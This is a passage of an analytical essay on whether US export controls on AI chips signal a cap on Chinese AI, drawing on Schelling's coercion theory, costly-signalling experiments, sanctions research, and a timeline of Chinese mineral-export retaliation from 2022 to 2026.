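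Most of these costs are installments. Nvidia's unsold stock was a sunk cost, but the company loses further sales only while a ban lasts, and the administration can end those losses by issuing licences. Quek notes that such a signal may need other support if the sender can stop incurring the cost. A Chinese planner who inferred a lasting policy from the H20 charge in April 2025 would have been wrong by July.

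The controls would tie Washington's hands only if a president who relaxed them suffered politically. Trump allowed exports of the H20 and then the H200, and any criticism he faced did not stop him. Senators' anger at Nvidia's December hearing suggests that the political damage from relaxing controls may be growing. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales would constrain a president more. Even then, Beijing would learn only that it could not buy a particular generation of chips for a time.

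Domestic motives make the inference harder still. If American voters or legislators reward a president for being tough on China, the controls may benefit him politically, and a government with no particular view of Chinese AI might impose them. Rush Doshi offers this kind of explanation for the November rule, attributing it to the controversy around Jensen Huang. Ordinary protectionism explains export bans less well, since they hurt American exporters, but it could account for some details, such as the warnings against Huawei's chips and the H200 conditions that put American customers first.

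The US government may also treat chips as something to trade, and Beijing could learn more about this possibility than about a cap. Suppose Beijing had thought there was a 45 percent chance that Washington wanted a general cap, a 45 percent chance that it had a narrow military aim, and a 10 percent chance that it treated chips as something to trade. Suppose it also thought that a trading government would approve nearly 900,000 advanced chips with 70 percent probability, and that a government with either of the other aims would do so with only 10 percent probability. After the approvals of early 2026, Beijing would raise its estimate for a trading government from 10 to 44 percent and lower the other two from 45 to 28 percent each. These figures are invented, but they show how a rival can learn more from a concession than it did from a penalty.

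### A penalty without a condition

Even if Beijing were certain that Washington wanted to cap Chinese AI, it would not know at what level. Suppose Beijing considers three ceilings equally likely: Chinese models may be no better than American ones, must stay a year behind, or must stay five years behind. If a government with any of these aims would have imposed the same controls, the 82 percent is divided equally among them, at about 27 percent each. Beijing would then be much surer that Washington is hostile, but would have learned nothing about which ceiling it wants.

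The main weakness of the chip controls as a red line is that the harm they do does not clearly depend on what China does, however costly they are to impose. Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that someone who wants to coerce a rival has to make the pain depend on the rival's behaviour. He used prison to show how this differs from brute force. Prison keeps criminals off the streets by locking up as many of them as possible, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, it succeeds when very few have to be locked up. American officials count smugglers caught and chips withheld, which is how one would judge controls meant to deny China chips.

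In Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, even the threat "One more step and I shoot" depends on an implied assurance that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. A footnote describes how Schelling's hints to one child that bad behaviour would make him angry could lose their effect when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". A Chinese laboratory that has already lost access to the best American chips is in a similar position. It is not clear that restraint would get the chips back, and the laboratory has nothing more to lose by carrying on unless it expects a further penalty.

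Another difficulty is that Chinese companies were already training large models in 2022. Schelling contrasted deterrence with "compellence", which makes a rival act. Stopping something already under way resembles compellence, because the side making the threat usually has to begin the punishment and continue it until the other complies. A demand that Chinese companies hold back would therefore raise the questions of how far and by when. According to Schelling, compellent threats tend to convey only the general direction of compliance. Beijing could gather from the chip controls that Washington wanted less Chinese computing power, but not how much less would satisfy it.

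Unconditional pressure may also encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent. Writing about surprise attack, Schelling argued that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to do so sooner. The stakes are lower with chips, but Chinese companies that expected tighter rules had the same reason to hurry, and they bought large stocks of A800s and H800s before the October 2023 rule.

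The controls may still coerce people below China's top leadership. Schelling observed that the bombs of 1940 terrified Londoners but mainly caused disruption for Churchill's government. A purchasing manager at ByteDance who fears the Entity List can avoid suspicious suppliers and expect to be safer. Xi has no comparable choice, because the rules slow the whole industry whatever he decides about how capable Chinese AI should be.

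### Can Beijing infer a limit from what the rules allow?

Defenders of the red-line reading can reply that a government need not state its limit in one sentence. BIS has revised its rules several times, and a reader could work out what Washington tolerates by comparing what each version left unrestricted. Western garrisons in Berlin didn't need to publish a list of acceptable Soviet behaviour, because everyone could see which ground they occupied. Schelling wrote that a tripwire "often demarcates the forbidden territory", and repeated controls might do the same for chips.

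The method has had some success. BIS has aimed its factory controls at advanced production, so the October 2022 advice on WeChat to expand older kinds of chipmaking has held up fairly well. A Chinese official could also infer that Washington tolerates ordinary commercial software such as recommender systems, and that it trades in older AI chips but withholds the newest.

A gap in the controls is informative only if officials left it on purpose. The H800, SMIC's 14-nanometre production and chips rented abroad all looked safe until BIS acted against them. Gaps that survive several revisions are more likely to be deliberate, but by the time Beijing can identify them, it has already made many of its investment decisions.

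The larger problem is that the gaps are all in the supply of chips and computing power. When DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, Beijing could see whether Washington would punish a capability. Washington shelved the blacklisting, which Beijing could take as permission to build such models or as a sign that Washington was waiting for a better moment. The reply therefore works for goods, where Beijing can roughly infer American preferences, but not for the capability of Chinese AI, because no rule has treated one level of Chinese performance differently from another.

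### What would stated conditions add?

The United States has withheld supplies to enforce a clear demand before. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against American wishes, and France announced that it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. Schelling reports that this worked. The French depended completely on the supplies. They knew exactly what they had to do to get them back, and everyone could see whether they had withdrawn.

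A similar offer on AI would tie chip licences to conduct that Beijing controls and Washington can verify. Washington might license a set number of H200s each year as long as inspectors could confirm that certain large data centres were not training models for cyberattacks. Beijing would learn which conduct worried Washington, and if it refused even a mild condition, American officials would have better evidence that it valued independence more than chips.

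The size of the demand would also carry information. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* found that a bigger demand can make a state look more determined, provided that both sides gain something from avoiding conflict and that the demand might fail. A modest demand suggests that the state would settle for even less. In the model, governments still make compromise offers, and this kind of signalling often makes conflict less likely. An American offer to sell the H200 in return for inspections might therefore lead Beijing to ask for Blackwell, but still leave both sides better off than if Washington had said nothing.

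Beijing would find a ceiling on Chinese AI humiliating to accept openly. Schelling noted that giving in to a compellent demand looks like submission, whereas a state that is deterred can claim it never planned to act. Xi, who has named China's right to development as a red line, could hardly announce such a ceiling in exchange for American chips. He has accepted limits on particular uses of AI that bind both countries, so a mutual condition would be easier for him to accept.

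Beijing would also have to believe the promise of relief, and a costly gesture might not convince it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a more extreme version of this problem, in which the United States must convince other countries that it will not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In this analysis, sunk costs fail because an aggressive government would willingly bear them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands might help a little, but a government about to dominate its rivals may not care about its reputation.

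Patell and Guest give two further reasons a government might break a promise, and both apply to chip licences. The first is a shift in power. Washington might promise relief while it needs Chinese minerals, then drop the promise once it has other suppliers. The second is a change in what the government wants, which an American election can bring about quickly. Trump could promise H200 chips in return for restraint, but his successor might not keep the promise.

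They think reducible costs are more promising, though they admit governments have little experience using them this way. They suggest that the United States place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word and get back if it kept it. Washington could do this with its share of H200 sales, and forfeit the money if it cut off supplies while China was meeting the conditions. At the $600 million a quarter estimated above, the fund would reach $2.4 billion in a year. A president who believed Chinese AI had become a serious danger would probably give that up without much hesitation.

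## Do experiments and past sanctions support the theory?

Researchers have tested costly signalling with games played for money, surveys of citizens and politicians, government archives and records of past sanctions. Most results support the claim that actions influence receivers more than words do. They give less support to the usual explanation, that receivers believe a signal because they work out what it cost the sender. This matters for the chip controls because the case that Beijing must have understood them rests largely on their cost to the United States.

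### Do receivers notice the price?

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran games in which one player could threaten another and choose whether to pay a cost to do so. Quek randomly gave some senders more reason to fight, and those senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But the players who received the threats were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A free threat deterred 51 percent of receivers in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory version at MIT.

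The cost in these games was only 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, but Quek set it so that, in theory, determined senders would pay and bluffers would not. A receiver who thought through the sender's incentives should have found the paid threat far more convincing. If Chinese officials behave like Quek's receivers, an American official who watched Nvidia lose billions of dollars may greatly overestimate what Beijing learned from the loss.

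Quek tested larger costs in the experiments that accompany his account of the four signalling mechanisms. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about an imaginary dispute in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a piece of territory. Each respondent read about one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"), then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings.

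| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost | Gain from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (could be chance) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. With the other mechanisms, a low cost produced slightly lower ratings than no cost, though those differences could be due to chance. This agrees with the earlier games, where a low sunk cost also failed to persuade. People seem to respond to a cost that looks high without considering whether a bluffer would have accepted it too. Quek also sees some support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can do harm by showing that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one.

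By that standard, the chip controls may have cost the United States too little. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge over the H20 was about 0.015 percent of annual US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. The loss was serious for Nvidia, but a Chinese official could reasonably place the cost to the United States near the bottom of Quek's scale.

Installments, which make up most of the cost of the controls, had the smallest effect in the experiment, but that result is uncertain because each group had only about 140 people. The margin of error around the 0.35 gain from installments runs from slightly below zero to about 0.8, which is almost as large as the gain from sunk costs. The experiment may still overstate the effect of the controls' installments, because Quek's respondents read that X would definitely pay its installments, and Washington does not have to.

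All four groups in the table's first column read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by more than a high sunk cost did. Quek's comparisons within each mechanism remain sound, because everyone in them read the same wording apart from the cost. Ranking the mechanisms against one another is riskier because the wording differed between them.

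The experiment differs most from the chip controls in how clear the threat was. Participants knew that X wanted Z to leave the territory and would otherwise go to war, so they only had to judge whether X meant it. Chinese officials also had to guess what Washington wanted and what it would do if refused. Evidence that a high cost makes a clear threat more believable therefore does not show that it helps people understand an unclear one.

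### Do different readers draw different conclusions?

Politicians may not think like the ordinary Americans who answered an online survey. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) asked decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and members of the public how credible they found a threat. Both groups found it more credible when the sender had sunk costs or tied its hands. This is the best reason to think that the online survey results apply to people in power.

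But the Israeli leaders differed widely in how credible they found the same signal. Their general views on foreign policy explained the differences, but their military and political experience did not. If the same is true in Beijing, an official with long experience of dealing with Washington could still read a new chip rule differently than American officials intended. However, the Israeli study concerned military threats, in a country whose politicians face voters.

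*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) used two survey experiments with the American public to test how existing beliefs affect the way people read a signal. The experiments concerned the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted costly limits on its programme. The people most likely to change their minds were those who had already needed the least reassurance. Costly signals therefore drove opinions further apart, whereas a simple model of learning predicts that evidence will bring them together.

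The experiments dealt with reassurance, so applying them to a penalty is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Chinese commentators saw the November 2026 rule as a cap on AI, as general containment, or as the result of a Washington power struggle, and each could find support in the same text.

People may also give hostile moves more weight than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) found that Americans in a representative survey judged a foreign country hostile when it mobilised even a small part of its army, but doubted it was being conciliatory even when it removed a large part. Bayes' rule doesn't include this bias, so it may overstate how much Beijing learned when Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips. If Chinese officials share the bias, they would give those approvals less weight and keep suspecting a cap.

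This bias would also make it harder for Washington to reassure Beijing. *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston College, argues that how much a government sacrifices to send a reassuring signal does not explain why policymakers believe some signals and dismiss others. Beijing refused most of the H200s it could have bought, as one would expect of a government that discounts friendly gestures, but a desire to protect Huawei's sales explains the refusal at least as well.

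These experiments all used American or Israeli respondents. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe surveyed people in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), but asked how they judged their own government. In two experiments about territorial disputes, respondents disapproved when Beijing explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. They approved of vague threats even when no action followed, and they were more willing to accept restraint now if the government promised success later.

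Chinese respondents in the Weiss and Dafoe experiments responded favorably to vague threats like MOFCOM's November 2026 warning of unspecified countermeasures. Officials could therefore have had reason to make that threat even if they had no plan to retaliate, so it is weak evidence that they saw the new rule as a grave warning.

### What moved the White House over Berlin?

Archives can show how real officials reacted when the stakes were high. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare how Soviet actions, public statements and private statements affected the White House during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin.

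Katagiri and Min took public statements from American translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, and private ones from State Department telegrams. They labelled a sample of passages by hand according to whether each expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to label the rest. They used the same method to find White House papers that showed concern about Soviet resolve, and found an average of about 2.5 a week. For actions, they identified 91 hostile events in *New York Times* reports.

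They then estimated how much one additional event or statement changed the weekly number of worried White House papers. The table gives the eventual change as a percentage of the weekly average. The ranges cover analyses with and without controls for factors such as American elections and other US–Soviet disputes.

| Soviet signal | All statements | Statements by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12 to 16% | 12 to 15% |
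| Private statement | 2 to 3% | 5 to 8% |
| Public statement | About −1% | 2 to 3% |

Actions appear in both columns because Katagiri and Min measured their effect alongside each set of statements. They could not distinguish the effect of public statements from zero. Private statements had a small but fairly reliable effect, and those from senior officials had roughly half the effect of an action. Even actions had only a modest influence, since it took two or three hostile events to produce one extra paper expressing worry.

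This order contradicts part of the theory. If leaders tie their hands by speaking in public, their public threats should be at least as believable as their actions and much more believable than what they say in private, but Katagiri and Min found public statements the least effective. They attribute this to noise. A government speaks publicly all the time, and to its own citizens, its allies and its enemies at once, so a foreign reader struggles to pick out the message meant for him. Consistent with this explanation, Soviet public statements varied more in how threatening they were than private ones did.

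Actions ranked first, as the theory's supporters would hope, but cost was probably not the reason. In 81 of the 91 events, Soviet or East German authorities detained or held up military convoys and other transport. Stopping a truck costs the side that stops it very little. Katagiri and Min themselves stress that actions stand out from the mass of documents because they are rare and vivid. Officials must also write memos about a stopped convoy, whatever they think of Soviet intentions. The method cannot fully separate these reactions, because it treats a rise in White House concern that coincides with a Soviet signal as an effect of that signal. The findings largely held when Katagiri and Min used signals from the week before.

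The chip controls are vivid to Chinese companies, and the Berlin evidence supports the view that Beijing paid more attention to them than to Yellen's assurances. That evidence also gives a reason to look beyond public speeches. If American officials privately told their Chinese counterparts which AI capabilities would provoke a harsher response, that message would not appear in the rules, and it might have influenced Beijing more than any public speech. The published accounts of the summits don't mention such a message, but both governments leave things out of those accounts.

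Nobody can repeat the Berlin study for Beijing, because the leadership's papers on chips are secret. Even in Washington during a nuclear crisis, top officials had limited attention to give. Katagiri and Min note that only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings they counted explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Xi and his colleagues probably see the chip rules mostly through summaries, which would be more likely to mention a new restriction than a change in a performance threshold.

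Governments can also misread each other's actions. Late on 24 October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on higher alert to show resolve to Moscow. Katagiri and Min recount that the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom decided Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. The two sides settled the matter through private messages. Beijing had a similar choice of explanations in November 2026, when BIS released the rental rule days after Jensen Huang's resignation.

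### Treaties, weapons and public threats

Studies of military commitments disagree about which kind of signal works. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared nuclear powers' formal alliances, which tie a government's hands, with stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil, which is mostly a sunk cost. They found that alliances with nuclear powers helped deter attacks, but stationing weapons abroad added no clear benefit.

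At face value, this favours tied hands, whereas Quek's respondents gained more confidence from a high sunk cost. Historical research offers tied hands even less support. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that the fear of punishment at home for backing down was crucial in any of them. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. A survey can tell people plainly that a leader will be punished at home for retreating, but in a real crisis the other side has to notice this and believe it.

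Another, simpler explanation for Fuhrmann and Sechser's result is that alliance treaties may deter attacks partly because they are clear. A treaty specifies which country is protected and what the ally will do if that country is attacked. A bomb in a storage vault is expensive, but its presence doesn't specify what would trigger a response. If clarity matters in this way, tying a president's hands with the AI Overwatch Act would not do much to turn the chip controls into a red line.

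There is some evidence that Chinese leaders have themselves used force to communicate. During the 1962 border crisis with India, Premier Zhou Enlai told colleagues that "to fight a bit" would make some people understand things more clearly, according to a history that Quek quotes. A leader who thinks this way about his own actions may also look for a message in a rival's. India, however, could connect the fighting with its own conduct on a particular border.

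### Sanctions with a known trigger

Sanctions are closer to chip controls than a threatened war is, because both are government restrictions on trade. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that after one state sanctioned another, the two were significantly more likely to have a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Democracies that imposed sanctions were especially prone to such disputes.

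Lektzian and Sprecher explain this as a failure of signalling. Leaders of democracies commit themselves in public, which makes it hard to back down, but voters and businesses press them to choose sanctions that cost little at home. The target sees that the sanctions cost the sender little, doubts the sender's resolve and resists, so the sender has to do more. The chip controls fit the first part of this account fairly well, since most American voters have lost nothing because of them.

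However, governments tend to sanction countries with which they already have serious quarrels, and those quarrels can lead to force on their own. The United States and China were at odds over Taiwan long before October 2022. The study therefore gives better evidence that sanctions and military disputes tend to occur together than that chip controls will cause a dispute. Conventional sanctions also usually come with a demand, so the target knows what the sanctioning government wants.

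The closest precedent for a penalty that marks a technological threshold is American policy on nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that acquired certain uranium enrichment or nuclear fuel reprocessing technology, both of which can yield material for a bomb. Nicholas Miller tested the effect of such penalties in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

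Miller found that sanctions failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But once Washington had made the threat of sanctions credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. The sanctions therefore fell mainly on isolated governments that had already decided to bear them, so the policy looks like a failure if we count only the sanctions actually imposed.

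South Korea shows how the threat could work. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger American support for its civilian nuclear programme and damage the alliance. Seoul cancelled the purchase early the next year. It knew which purchase to give up, and it relied on American troops for its defence.

Washington's wider interests could undo the threat. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but wanted Pakistani help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Congress allowed aid to resume in 1981, and Pakistan kept working on the bomb. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when Washington shelved DeepSeek's blacklisting for the sake of the trade truce.

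China resembles the countries on which nonproliferation sanctions failed. Its companies were already training large models when the United States imposed the export controls in 2022, its government does not rely on the United States for protection, and no American law had specified beforehand which AI capability would bring a penalty. China has since had four years to build substitutes and get used to doing without the restricted chips.

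A defender of the controls could reply, as Miller argues, that successful deterrence is hard to see. Beijing may have held back from some larger AI project, such as a state-run effort to build superintelligence, because it feared what Washington would do next. Miller could look for hidden deterrence by comparing many countries that depended on the United States to different degrees, before and after the threat became credible. Nobody can make that comparison for the chip controls, because they have a single target. The shortage of chips would also hold back a large Chinese project even if Beijing feared nothing further.

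Miller's findings apply better to the governments that host the computing power China rents. Under the November rule, Malaysia and its neighbours know the threshold and the penalties for tolerating evasion. They depend on American chips, and because many of the data centres have not been built yet, they can still stay below the threshold without giving up much. But they could lose Chinese customers by complying, and the US president, who has traded away chip restrictions before, may not enforce this one.

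## Did the controls provoke retaliation?

China openly retaliated against American technology controls in December 2024 and October 2025, both times by restricting minerals that foreign manufacturers need. It took several other measures after US chip rules, but usually denied that they were aimed at the United States. Its strongest retaliation, in October 2025, followed a US rule that covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and set no threshold for chips or AI.

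The table lists the main cases and the number of days between each American action and the Chinese response. It leaves out China's responses to tariffs.

| US action | Chinese response | Days | Link Beijing stated | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip rules | 12 December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization | 66 | Explicit | None likely |
| 7 October 2022: first chip rules | 21 May 2023: partial ban on Micron's products | 226 | None; cited network security | Japanese controls on chipmaking tools; G7 statement on economic coercion |
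| 7 October 2022: first chip rules | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 269 | None; cited national security | Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, published on 30 June |
| 17 October 2023: revised chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 | None; cited national security | EU inquiry into Chinese electric cars; update of older graphite controls |
| 2 December 2024: memory controls and 140 blacklistings | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 | US abuse of export controls | Trump's threat of new tariffs |
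| 13 January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | 16 January 2025: promise to examine complaints about cheap American chips | 3 | None; cited US subsidies | US inquiry into older types of Chinese chip |
| 13 May 2025: guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips | 21 May 2025: legal threat against anyone who enforces it | 8 | Explicit | None likely |
| 12 September 2025: new blacklistings | 13 September 2025: inquiries into American chip prices and chip policy | 1 | Chip controls cited in the policy inquiry | Trade talks due to open the next day |
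| 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | 10 | Security at first; US measures criticised three days later | US port fees; preparation for the Busan summit |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat on 17 November, with no countermeasure tied to the rule by 4 December | 1 | Explicit | None likely |

A short gap between an American measure and a Chinese one is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because Washington restricts some Chinese company or technology in most months. If it did so exactly once every thirty days, a Chinese measure announced on a random date would fall within three days of the latest American one about a tenth of the time, and within ten days a third of the time. Ministries also need weeks to draft an export control, so one announced the day after an American measure was probably drafted earlier and held until there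 was an occasion to use it.

### Micron, gallium and graphite

China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023. In May the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, citing serious network security problems that it did not describe. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy similar chips from South Korean and domestic suppliers. Micron estimated that it might lose about half its sales to customers headquartered in China.

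The October 2022 rules were a likely motive, but the timing suggests the regulator was responding at least as much to America's allies. The regulator opened the review on the day Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment. It published the result a day after the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies criticised economic coercion at a summit in Japan.

The gallium and germanium controls have a similar history. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast electronics, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared equipment. From August 2023 Chinese exporters needed a licence to sell either metal to any country. MOFCOM denied targeting any particular country, but a former vice-minister of commerce, Wei Jianguo, told China Daily that the controls were only the start of China's countermeasures. The Dutch government had published its restrictions on ASML's machines three days before China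 announced its controls, whereas the American chip rules were almost nine months old. Beijing was probably warning all the governments that were restricting chip technology.

China's graphite controls are harder to attribute to the US chip controls. Three days after BIS replaced its 2022 test for chips, MOFCOM announced licence requirements for graphite exports. But China had kept some graphite under temporary controls since 2006, and the European Union had just opened an inquiry into Chinese electric cars, whose batteries contain graphite. The timing suggests a link, but MOFCOM offered no other evidence of one.

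### The ban of December 2024

There is much less doubt that MOFCOM's notice of 3 December 2024 was retaliation. It came a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 organisations, and it applied to the United States alone. A MOFCOM spokesperson justified it by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and arbitrarily restricting sales to China.

The first clause of the notice banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the second clause generally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer and ordered stricter checks on graphite. MOFCOM also warned that it would hold companies in other countries liable if they passed the goods on to Americans.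 Chinese officials had long complained about Washington claiming this kind of authority abroad.

China's first comprehensive regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, one day before the American rules, and gave MOFCOM a better legal tool than it had in 2022. This may partly explain why China responded mildly in 2022 and firmly in 2024, even if its leaders were just as angry both times.

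The ban was weaker than it looked, and Washington kept its memory controls. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But the United States needs only small amounts of gallium and germanium. Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese supplies of both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. Middlemen also got round the ban, much as Chinese companies got round the chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

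A week after BIS issued those controls, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The regulator did not mention export controls, but it had approved the purchase with conditions four years earlier, so the timing suggests retaliation.

### What the tariff war taught Beijing

China's most effective measure, its licensing of rare earth exports, began as a response to tariffs. In February 2025, as Trump's first new tariffs took effect, China restricted exports of tungsten and four other metals. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. American carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days in May.

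The chip controls did not cause these measures. Washington restricted the H20 in the same month, but by then each government was responding to the other's tariffs every few days, so nobody can identify a separate Chinese response to that restriction. The episode mattered later because Beijing learned from it that a shortage of magnets could stop an American assembly line, which a shortage of gallium had not done.

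On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs. The next day BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, warning that using them anywhere in the world could break US rules, though it soon softened the wording. On 21 May MOFCOM threatened legal action under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against any organisation or person that helped enforce the guidance. In early June it said the US had broken the Geneva agreement by issuing the guidance, halting sales of chip-design software and cancelling Chinese students' visas.

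American officials complained that China was approving rare-earth exports too slowly. Anger over Ascend may have contributed to the delays, but MOFCOM was also processing thousands of applications under a new licensing system. Retaliation through slow licensing is easy to deny because a ministry can blame the paperwork. The Business Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were still complaining about magnet deliveries in early November 2026. The remote-access rule cannot explain those delays because BIS had not yet released it.

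### Autumn 2025

Until 29 September 2025, a subsidiary of a blacklisted company could usually buy American technology unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. The affiliates rule then extended the parent's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, counting their shares together. For example, it restricted a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. BIS put the rule into effect at once, with a 60-day exemption for some transactions, and described it as closing a loophole.

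The rule reached thousands of Chinese companies, most of which had nothing to do with AI. It came two weeks after trade talks in Madrid and ten days after a friendly phone call between Trump and Xi. MOFCOM condemned the rule and promised to respond.

China then closed for a long national holiday. On 9 October, the first working day afterwards, MOFCOM announced the widest export controls it had ever issued. It added five rare earths to the seven it already controlled, along with equipment for processing them, some lithium batteries and more superhard materials. It also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A foreign factory could need Beijing's permission to export a $1,000 component containing a dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths.

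MOFCOM borrowed a good deal from BIS. Its claim over foreign goods resembled the foreign direct product rule. It said it would generally refuse licences to companies on its own control lists and to their subsidiaries, using the same 50 percent test that Washington had just adopted. It promised case-by-case review for materials used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, and for research on AI with potential military uses. This was one of the few mentions of AI in China's countermeasures, and it concerned how the AI would be used, without setting a capability threshold.

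On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, together with export controls on "any and all critical software". He said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. The S&P 500 share index fell 2.7 percent. Two days later Trump wrote that all would be fine with China.

MOFCOM first justified its controls by citing the military uses of rare earths. On 12 October, responding to Trump's threat, it complained that Washington had imposed a series of new restrictions since the Madrid talks. It cited the affiliates rule, which it said affected thousands of companies, and new US fees on Chinese ships. The affiliates rule is therefore the most likely trigger. But officials could hardly have written six detailed announcements in ten days, most of which fell during a holiday. They had probably prepared the controls earlier, perhaps to strengthen their position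 before Xi met Trump, and used them when BIS gave them a reason.

Negotiators settled the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan on the 30th. Each side put its latest weapon aside:

- Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff. It also cut an existing tariff by ten percentage points and suspended the port fees.
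- Beijing suspended the controls of 9 October for a year, though it kept the rare-earth licences of April. It also suspended the second clause of its December 2024 notice, which allowed gallium, germanium and antimony to be sold to American civilian buyers again, and agreed to buy American soybeans.

The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

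### AI limits or bargaining power?

Beijing had good reason to conclude that restricting rare earth exports worked. When it restricted gallium exports in response to the 2024 memory controls, Washington kept the controls. When it restricted rare earths in response to the affiliates rule, Washington suspended the rule within six weeks. Afterwards the administration delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and mostly stopped adding Chinese names to the Entity List. By that measure, China deterred the United States more successfully than the chip controls deterred China. American officials knew which kind of action would lead China to cut off rare earth magnets, and they could expect supplies to continue if they refrained.

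American officials can reply that Beijing backed down too, since it suspended its three-week-old controls after Trump threatened a tariff. Chinese negotiators had enough leverage to stop a new restriction, but the truce left the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 in place. Trump allowed H200 sales to China five weeks after Busan, and the announced terms included no Chinese concession.

Washington learned that depending on China for critical minerals was risky. Ten days before Busan, Trump signed an agreement with Australia to develop other sources. A year later, three US government departments warned companies that China had "weaponised" its control of rare earths, according to The Business Times.

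None of this concerned how capable Chinese AI may become. Neither government offered or demanded a limit on AI at Busan. The severity of China's responses also did not depend on how directly a rule addressed AI capability. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the only US export control with a threshold for the computing used to train a model, and Beijing's response was mild. MOFCOM protested, then promised to look into complaints about cheap American chips. Nine months later, Beijing threatened factories around the world over a rule about company ownership. The comparison is imperfect, because Biden issued the AI rule with a week left in office and Beijing could hope that Trump would drop it, as he did in May. Still, the number of Chinese companies affected and the minerals Beijing was ready to restrict explain its responses better than any concern about a ceiling on AI.

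Beijing also learned from American rules how to write its own. On 16 October 2026, a month before the remote-access rule, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models that Chinese companies install on computers abroad, but not foreigners' online use of models running elsewhere.

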